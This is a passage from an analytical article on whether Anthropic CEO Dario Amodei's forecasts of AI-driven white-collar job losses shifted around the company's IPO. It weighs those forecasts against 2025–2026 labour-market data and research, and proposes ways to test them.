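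| Date | Occasion and audience | Message on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | CBS interview, for television viewers | AI first helps junior office staff and later replaces them |
| 26 January 2026 | Long essay, for general readers | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| 5 May 2026 | Finance briefing in New York, for the press | If AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands |
| 10 June 2026 | Policy essay, for governments | Lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" |
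| June 2026 | Bloomberg and ABC News interviews | He is as concerned as before, and repeats the 2025 figures |
| 12 September 2026 | Essay on slowing AI, for companies and governments | "Serious economic disruption" is one of several risks |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, for investors | Disruption like that of earlier technologies, but greater |

### Before the alleged change

In the CBS interview, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that AI could at first augment and eventually replace entry-level workers in finance, consulting and technology, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He also said designing AI to help workers would not be enough in the long run.

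In his January essay, Amodei used the history of farming to explain how one stage leads to the other. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but farmers did more of what was left, and their number may have grown. Finally, tractors and combine harvesters did almost everything, and farm employment collapsed. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Their descendants found work in factories and then in offices.

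He wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, because it is improving much faster than farm machinery did and can do a much wider range of work. He called it a general substitute for human labour. A graduate who couldn't find a job in law might once have tried finance or consulting, which need similar general abilities, but AI is getting better at all three at once. It would probably also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

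He agreed in the same essay that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and complained that some critics had overlooked his forecast's range of one to five years. So low unemployment in early 2026 gave him no particular reason to revise it.

### The New York briefing

On 5 May, Amodei appeared on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, for the first time, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive.

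Amodei was invoking the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power encouraged people to use more of it. The same might happen with office work. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and law firms may need at least as many lawyers as before.

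Whether they do depends on how much demand grows. Suppose 100 people review contracts and AI takes over 90 percent of the work in each job. Each contract now takes a person a tenth of the time, so the same 100 people can review ten times as many. They all keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as many contracts reviewed. If demand only triples, 30 people can do all the work and the other 70 lose their jobs. The general rule is:

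workers needed = original workers × growth in demand × share of work still done by people

Here, growth in demand means new demand divided by old demand, so the example works out as 100 × 3 × 0.1 = 30. The result changes quickly as AI takes over more of the job:

| Share of each job AI does | Demand needed to keep all 100 workers | Workers needed if demand triples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the old level | 150 |
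| 90% | 10 times | 30 |
| 99% | 100 times | 3 |
| 100% | No amount is enough | 0 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent automation removes nine-tenths of the work that people still do. Demand then has to rise tenfold again to keep everyone employed. This is why it matters so much that AI companies keep finding the tasks their models do badly and training the next model on them.

A tenfold rise in demand is more plausible than it sounds if prices fall far enough. If reviewing a contract costs a tenth as much, clients can buy ten times as many reviews for the same money. But AI isn't free, so the price probably wouldn't fall quite that far, and some of the money would go to companies such as Anthropic instead of to the reviewers. Clients also may not have ten times as many contracts to review.

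The rule gives the number of workers needed but not which workers get the jobs. Lichtenberg points out that higher demand for legal services could help partners at big law firms but hurt first-year associates, whose document-review work has disappeared. Amodei's original warning was about people like those associates, so he could still be right about entry-level jobs even if a Jevons effect preserved total employment in law.

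Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly but a person still needs the usual time for the last tenth, the job can go at most ten times as fast. Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox complement each other, though Lichtenberg describes them as competing. The law explains why each worker can produce up to ten times as much, and the paradox offers a reason to hope that customers will buy it.

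Amodei qualified his optimism, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the extra strain on the economy might bring "this big disruption". The Jevons effect takes time because customers have to find uses for the cheaper service, employers have to expand and workers have to retrain. Delay can also hide job losses. Lichtenberg gives the example of bank tellers, who did not disappear as soon as cash machines arrived but whose numbers fell sharply over two decades.

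Amodei had already made the Jevons argument in his January essay, using the same calculation, in which machines do 90 percent of a job and people do ten times more of the remaining 10 percent. In the essay, this was the middle stage of the farming story, before machines do almost everything. According to Lichtenberg's report, in New York he described that middle stage and warned about speed, but did not say he would bet against the hopeful outcome.

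### The charge of softening before the share sale

Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the new tone. Amodei might have changed his mind because of new evidence, or talk of a "bloodbath" might have become too damaging socially and politically, particularly while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

Three weeks later, Fortune connected the change to the companies' plans to go public. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* that the two men were now "admitting they were wrong". Altman had admitted this to the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, saying he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

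Rogelberg's evidence about Amodei is his remark about 90 and 10 percent, in which he doesn't admit a mistake. She also describes his earlier forecast as the loss of half of white-collar jobs, when he had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The omission makes his supposed retreat look bigger than it could have been.

The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) reported on 11 June that technology executives had been more optimistic for about a month, as public opinion turned against AI. On the same day, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, included Amodei among the executives who had changed their tone. It cited Business Insider for the claim that they had done so because their companies were preparing to go public. Most of the article, however, is about his new warning of large and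 lasting job losses.

Griffiths (2026) makes a weaker claim in a Business Insider article published two days later, *AI leaders are shifting how they talk about AI's job impact*. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed they were taking steps towards IPOs, but does not say that this caused the change in how executives talk about jobs. The executives he describes as changing their tone are Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft. He calls Amodei the industry's leading voice on job displacement.

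On 30 June, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) again counted Amodei among those who had softened their warnings about jobs. As evidence, it cited his argument that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. It also quoted the podcast host Steve Dowling, who thought executives' statements were "part fundraising". Axios advised readers to consider a prediction's timing as well as its content, but it left out the much darker essay that Amodei had published 20 days earlier.

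A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to calm the public, because hostility can lead to rules and delays that cost AI companies money. Griffiths reports that Seattle had just suspended construction of new data centres for a year, and that 71 percent of Americans in a May poll thought AI development was moving too quickly.

This charge is hard to combine with the older one, that Amodei exaggerates job losses to sell Claude. He used the gentler argument at a briefing on financial services, with a bank's chief executive beside him, which would have been a good place to promise savings on staff. A critic might answer that he tells each group what it wants to hear, since employers like predictions of job losses and the public doesn't, but the briefing doesn't fit that explanation either.

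### What he said in June

The June essay is the best test of whether Amodei changed his message with the audience, because he controlled its wording and Anthropic was already preparing to go public. In it, he described a possible future stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which the economy grows rapidly but many people don't share in the gains. He also suggested that lasting job loss might be inherent in a technology that broadly copies human thinking.

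In a footnote, he returned to the Jevons paradox, which he had described at the New York briefing five weeks earlier. He wrote that the mechanisms by which labour markets usually recover, including that one, "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology". He said the same of comparative advantage, the theory that people could still find work in whatever AI is relatively less good at.

The essay was partly optimistic, as he expected AI to create new economic opportunities, including billion-dollar companies run by one person. But he also proposed taxes that prospective investors in Anthropic were unlikely to welcome. He suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax to pay for a basic income if the demand for labour fell permanently.

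That week he also repeated his forecast to ABC News, with the same figures for jobs and unemployment as in May 2025, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Only his figure for economic growth had changed, from 10 percent a year to between 5 and 10 percent.

Fortune's account of him also changed. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had "moderated somewhat" in May and "reescalated" in June. This is fairer than saying he had admitted he was wrong, but it still describes him as changing direction and then changing back.

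Even that sequence is doubtful, because Amodei may have recorded the Bloomberg interview before the New York briefing. Bloomberg released the interview, in which he said he was "still of the same order of concern", on 10 June. But a photograph caption in Lichtenberg's July article dates an interview with him for the same programme to 30 April, five days before the briefing. Bloomberg may have filmed him more than once. If he made the remark on 30 April, he expressed the darker view less than a week before the lighter one, and he can't have been responding to the charge that he had softened.

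### Autumn and the prospectus

June was still five months before the shares began trading, so a critic could argue that any softening for investors would come later. Amodei's September essay offers little support for this. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he mentions economic disruption only briefly, but his subject was the control of AI, so this does not mean he had become less worried about jobs.

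The prospectus gives the critics more support. In January Amodei had argued that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that make the usual recovery unlikely. The prospectus's sentence on disruption, which Hindustan Times quoted, instead presents AI as similar to those technologies, differing only in scale. Someone reading only that sentence might expect a larger version of a problem that economies have always overcome. The passage then turns to Anthropic's research on the economy and omits the figures on jobs and unemployment that Amodei had repeated in June.

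The prospectus is the clearest softening of his message in the sequence, and it was written for people deciding whether to buy shares. It is weak evidence about Amodei's own views, because lawyers help write a prospectus and it mainly covers risks to investors, who might profit from job losses.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises the filing for saying little about the risks to people other than investors, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic could have said more about those risks in the filing itself. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects, who would presumably include workers who lose their jobs to Claude.

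Amodei does not appear to have made a new forecast about jobs between September and early December. The video-game suggestion that made news in November was years old. He may have stayed silent on the forecast for legal reasons, because American rules restrict what companies say around a share sale. In late October, Anthropic cited those "quiet-period" rules when it declined to comment for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

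### A new forecast or a different emphasis

Someone who changes a forecast gives a new number, date or probability. Altman came close to doing this when he said that the losses he had expected by 2026 had not happened and that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", though he added that the risk remained. Suleyman, who had predicted in February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, later said he had been misunderstood and that a lawyer's tasks could be automated without eliminating the lawyer's job.

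Amodei's figures in June 2026 were the same as in May 2025, but his forecast has become slightly looser in two ways. Axios reported that AI could "wipe out" the jobs, while in his January essay he wrote "displace" in one place and "disrupted" in another, and a job can be disrupted without disappearing. He also repeated the range of one to five years in November 2025. Counted from then, it ends in November 2030, six months later than the original. If the range restarts each time he repeats it, the forecast can never be proved wrong, so he ought to give it a fixed end date.

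Describing two stages of one forecast is different, because AI could create office jobs at first and eliminate them later. In the contract example, if demand triples and stays there, the firms need more than the original 100 reviewers until AI does two-thirds of the work, and fewer after that. Someone could honestly predict both a hiring boom and mass layoffs from the same assumptions. Axios reported in May 2025 that Amodei already expected automation to overtake augmentation within a couple of years. He described the two stages again on CBS in November and in more detail in January, so he did not invent them to explain away his remarks in New York.

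Amodei's forecast seems to have stayed much the same, but he stressed different parts of it to different audiences. He emphasised the hopeful stage at the bank briefing and the later losses when he wrote for governments. Hoover, a senior correspondent at Business Insider, thinks Amodei and Altman had both hedged their warnings all along. Little evidence therefore supports the claim that Amodei abandoned the forecast for the sake of the IPO, although Anthropic did use milder language with investors in its prospectus.

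Critics can still fault Amodei for not telling the New York audience, too, that he would bet against the hopeful outcome. He should have, because he had accused other AI companies of "sugar-coating" the future of work. A student deciding whether to train as a lawyer would have drawn very different conclusions from the January essay than from the reported remarks at the briefing.

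## What the job figures show so far

Amodei has forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. The unemployment forecast is much easier to check because the US government measures unemployment every month but publishes no count of entry-level white-collar jobs.

### The forecast in numbers

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. In November 2026 it contained 170.5 million Americans, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. In a labour force of the same size, Amodei's forecast would mean this:

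| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (November 2026) | 6.9 million | |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.2 million |

The forecast's two parts, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, are hard to reconcile at the top of that range. If those losses caused the whole rise in unemployment and nobody affected found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs before the losses for unemployment to reach 10 percent. For it to reach 20 percent, there would have to be about 54 million, a third of all the jobs Americans now have. Junior office work can hardly make up that much of the economy, so AI would have to displace many other workers too. Amodei may well expect that, since he thinks AI could replace human labour in general, but the forecast as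 Axios reported it doesn't include those wider losses.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who are not available for work or have not looked for it in the past four weeks. The rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Over the year the labour force shrank by about a million. Counting all of those people as unemployed would put the rate at about 4.6 percent. Economists mostly attribute the shrinking labour force to retirements and tighter immigration, and the number of people outside it who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, so the number of discouraged office workers left out of the official rate has probably not surged.

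Employment has fallen in some of the industries Amodei named and risen in others. Finance and related businesses have lost 129,000 jobs since employment there peaked in May 2025, the month of his warning, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. But high interest rates also hurt those businesses. Professional and business services, which include law firms and consultancies, gained 269,000 jobs in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.6 percent in October.

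### Peter McCrory's essay

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in an essay on X that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. The essay was based on 18 months of the company's research. As Lichtenberg reported, unemployment in June was 4.2 percent, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades.

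National totals can hide trouble in a few occupations, so McCrory also compared workers according to how much of their work people use Claude to automate. He and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had explained the method in March, in a study published by Anthropic:

1. They started with a government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations, and with earlier estimates of which tasks a language model could at least double in speed.
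2. They checked which of those tasks people were giving to Claude at work. A task that Claude automated counted in full, and one in which it helped a person counted half.
3. They averaged the results for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of a worker's time.

The resulting score was 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data-entry clerks, but zero for cooks and lifeguards. Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, to compare the highest-scoring quarter of workers with the 30 percent who scored zero.

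The method compares how unemployment changes in the two groups. If it rose from 3 to 5 percent among the exposed workers and from 5 to 6 percent among the others, AI might be responsible for the extra point. If it rose by two points in both groups, the method would show no effect from AI, since a recession would be the more likely cause.

In March the gap had barely changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. McCrory updated the analysis in July and still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. The test isn't very sensitive, though. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that it would detect a difference of about one percentage point. One percent of the most exposed quarter of the labour force is more than 400,000 people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand of them out of work without the test detecting it.

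They did find a possible effect on hiring. Since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 had started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate averaging 14 percent below the 2022 level. The result was only just statistically significant, and there was no such drop for older workers. McCrory wrote in July that hiring of young people in these occupations had softened over the past year.

The unemployment comparison misses many of the people Amodei was talking about. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in the unemployment rate for any occupation, even if she is looking for work as a lawyer or analyst.

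McCrory also said, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. His main reason was that AI remains very uneven. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government database, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch its mistakes. He conceded that things could turn out very differently if AI began to automate innovation.

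### Why the essay was awkward for Amodei

In June, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be inherent in AI. A month later, Anthropic's head of economics looked for job losses in the company's data and found hardly any. Lichtenberg described Anthropic as straddling two positions. He argued that if AI were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in exposed occupations should already have diverged from unemployment in other occupations.

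Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had earlier drawn a similar contrast between the forecast and research that Anthropic released in January, which suggested that AI was changing how people work rather than whether they work.

Neither comparison shows a contradiction in Amodei's position. McCrory was describing the present and the following year, while Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030. Amodei had also agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. When Massenkoff and McCrory published their method in March, they said they wanted it ready "before meaningful effects have emerged", according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026).

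But if McCrory is right about July 2027, Amodei's forecast leaves only 34 months for unemployment to climb from about 4 percent to at least 10. It has risen faster before, doubling from 5 to 10 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009 and jumping within weeks in 2020, though a worldwide financial crisis caused the first rise and a pandemic the second. If Amodei thinks a large rise could come sooner than McCrory does, he should explain why.

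### What is happening to young workers

The evidence most favourable to Amodei comes from Stanford economists who study payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They call young workers in jobs exposed to AI "canaries in the coal mine". *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) uses data up to June 2026. It reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

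From November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would have ended with about 89 and the other with about 110. The gap is 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110, not because 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. Close to half of the gap comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less.

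Much of the pattern fits Amodei's account of how job losses would begin. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and he told Axios that the losses would start this way. Employment has declined in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, but is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their work. It has fallen for young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen for older workers in jobs that depend on experience.

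Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused all this. The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gaps are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson is worried, and called the effects on entry-level workers "real, persistent and widening", according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*.

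Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the labour market. One might expect a rise if young people were losing their route into office work. Graduates' unemployment normally runs almost two percentage points higher in those months, so they compared the summer with previous summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

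This doesn't contradict the Stanford finding. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but takes a job in a hotel isn't counted in the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed either. If this happened to enough people, Amodei could be right about entry-level office jobs and badly wrong about unemployment.

### Broader studies

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the mix of jobs Americans do has changed since ChatGPT's release, to see whether AI is affecting it. In a Brookings article about their first report, the lab's researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. They found a largely stable labour market. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test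 AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

That is good evidence against widespread displacement up to that point, but the approach is poor at detecting the early stage Amodei described. If law firms hire fewer trainees and keep everyone else, the number of people working in law barely changes for a few years.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, looked beyond the United States in its annual *Employment Outlook*. Young graduates have had a harder time relative to other workers in every place it analysed, but the trend began before the pandemic. Firms started using language models heavily between mid-2023 and early 2024, and the OECD found no turning point around then, either in graduates' relative unemployment or in advertisements for exposed jobs. It concluded that the role of language models so far "appears to be limited".

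The OECD offers another explanation for results like Stanford's. Many exposed jobs are in industries such as finance and information, which cut hiring quickly when the economy weakens, and employers who cut hiring tend to start with beginners. An ordinary slowdown could therefore look like an effect of AI. The Stanford economists have allowed for interest rates, which answers only part of this objection. However, the OECD finished gathering its data in June 2026, only five months after Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Its analysis mostly covers the effect of chatbots, while Amodei's forecast depends much more on agents.

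### Layoffs and job projections

News outlets reported more layoffs attributed to AI in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). But companies' explanations are weak evidence. Some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so these explanations may overstate its role. They may also understate it, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off or announcing the change. Human resources executives say AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR. Layoff counts therefore miss most of the decline in young workers' employment, which the payroll data show came mainly through reduced hiring.

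Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs studied job losses linked to AI without relying on what companies say. They examined more than 15,000 workers who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, using a government survey that doesn't record whether AI was the reason. They scored each worker on how exposed the occupation was to AI, how widely the industry used AI and whether the employer had abolished the position, and classified the top 30 percent as likely displaced by AI. From 2025, people in exposed jobs took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find new work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The bank found no significant difference for layoffs before 2023.

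This suggests that losing a job exposed to AI has become worse for the worker. It can't show how many people AI has displaced, because the economists chose the 30 percent cut-off themselves.

Government projections are slightly weaker for the jobs most exposed to AI. As Lichtenberg reported, McCrory pointed out in his essay that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower growth through 2034 for customer support staff, technical writers and data-entry workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found only a weak link between exposure and projected growth, with each 10-point increase on their exposure scale lowering the bureau's projection for the decade by 0.6 percentage points. They also note that the bureau's projections have predicted little better than a simple extension of past trends. Even if the projections are right, slower growth would be far less severe than the loss of half the jobs.

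### Tasks and jobs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the idea that AI could wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused executives who make such claims of "conflating jobs with tasks", The News International reported. Amodei's forecast covered only entry-level office jobs, but Huang's objection also applies to it.

A job consists of many tasks. A junior lawyer reviews contracts, but she also talks to clients, asks colleagues what they meant and notices when a document is missing. AI can take over the reviewing and still leave her with plenty to do. Some economists think that in jobs where every task depends on the others, employment may not fall until AI can do at least part of every task. Programmers' score of 75 percent on Anthropic's scale therefore doesn't mean that three in four programmers are about to lose their jobs.

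Amodei replied in his June interview with Bloomberg that *The Adolescence of Technology* has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. The essay does discuss it, including the possibility that people do more of whatever work AI leaves them (the Jevons paradox), so Huang was wrong to suggest that Amodei had overlooked the distinction. Amodei could still be wrong about how many jobs will disappear.

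The distinction also protects jobs less than Huang implies. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimated in November that about 10 people with AI could handle much of the analytical work of the council, which had roughly 35 staff in his time. The council could manage with far fewer economists even if AI could not do any one economist's whole job. If 10 people could do all the work of 35, demand for the council's analysis would have to rise to three and a half times its previous level to keep all 35 busy.

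Demand for economists might grow, though. EconoTimes reports that Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said AI tools he built in two federal offices helped to increase it. Furman was assessing what AI could do and did not propose any staff cuts. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where future senior economists will come from if the junior roles disappear.

Huang and Amodei disagree mainly about demand and about how long people will keep an advantage in the tasks that remain. Massenkoff and McCrory found in March that people were using Claude for 33 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of them. Huang can cite this gap as evidence that employers have automated little so far, though it also supports Amodei's case because they could still automate much more.

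### Whether the forecast has failed

The forecast runs to May 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 does not refute it. But anyone who took "one to five years" to mean the losses would probably come early has good reason to feel misled.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks that AI's effects on jobs so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five or more years, according to the Harvard Gazette. One reason is that companies are still bad at using AI. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that it can automate or assist with 41 percent of work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He expects the use of AI to grow as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive.

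Elmendorf expects most people who lose their jobs to AI to find new ones. He and two colleagues described a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million people, or 2 percent of the labour force, out of work at any given time. Added to today's rate, that would bring unemployment to about 6 percent, which would be a serious problem but still well below Amodei's lower figure. Another scenario has persistently high unemployment, and they declined to say how likely each scenario was.

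Anthropic's own economists also leave the question open. On the company's page *What will our economic future look like?*, readers can enter their own predictions about AI's abilities and see a model's resulting projections for growth, jobs and unemployment.

The word "could" makes the forecast very hard to refute. If unemployment is 5 percent in 2030, Amodei can still say that 20 percent was possible. People could score his forecast if he gave a probability, but they can't score "could". One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If unemployment never reached 10 percent, a forecaster who had put the chance of its doing so at 90 percent would score 0.81, and one who had put it at 20 percent would score 0.04.

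A fair test therefore has to ask whether events are moving towards the forecast. The thresholds below are rough, and a sceptic might reasonably choose others:

| Measure | Latest figure | Would support the forecast by mid-2028 | Would support it by May 2030 | Would count against it by May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 4.0% | 6% or more | 10% or more | Below 6% |
| Extra rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers | About zero | 3 points or more | 20 points or more | Below 3 points |
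| Shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs | 19% | 35% or more | 50% or more | Below 30% |

The figures in the second row follow from the size of the group. A rise of 3 points would double unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. Massenkoff and McCrory compare such a doubling to a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". If that quarter accounted for the whole increase in overall unemployment from 4 to 10 percent, its unemployment rate would have to rise by about 24 points.

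The third row is the closest public stand-in for entry-level office jobs, and anyone can follow the payroll data on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. The shortfall grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would be about 28 percent in mid-2028 and 36 percent in May 2030, so it would have to grow much faster to reach half by then. If by mid-2028 unemployment is still about 4 percent, exposed workers are doing no worse than others and the shortfall has stopped growing, the forecast will look very unlikely to come true. A sudden collapse could still make it come true, and Amodei said that employers might change their minds almost overnight.

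A recession might push unemployment to 10 percent without much help from AI, so it matters whether unemployment rises more among workers exposed to AI than among others. But if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, unemployment would rise everywhere, and the gap between the two groups might stay small even if AI was the cause. Displaced workers might also stop looking for jobs, so researchers should track employment as well as unemployment.

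Amodei's warning could prevent the job losses he predicts. If Congress paid firms to keep their junior staff and the losses never came, he could fairly claim some credit. But he would need to point to a policy large enough to have prevented them, and there isn't one yet.

### A wrong forecast and a dishonest one

Job figures can show whether Amodei's warning was accurate, but not whether he was honest. If unemployment is 4.5 percent in May 2030 and young people are finding office jobs easily, he will have raised a false alarm, but that won't show that he lied. A doctor who warns that a lump may be cancer has not lied if it proves harmless. If unemployment reaches 15 percent, his critics will have been wrong about the economy, but he could still have been exaggerating what he believed in 2025 and turned out to be right by luck.

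Evidence of dishonesty would have to show what Amodei thought when he spoke. Internal forecasts much milder than his public ones would be damaging, as would a message telling colleagues that the numbers were chosen for effect. McCrory's essay doesn't show this. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published his doubts under his own name, where any reporter could compare them with Amodei's statements. A company trying to deceive the public about jobs would probably have kept him quiet.

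Amodei's forecast may be sincere and still careless. He gave the public two alarming numbers without a calculation, a probability or a definition of the jobs he meant, and he kept repeating them after Anthropic's own economists had begun to publish careful measurements. He could fix much of this quickly by saying how likely he thinks 10 percent unemployment is, and by what date.
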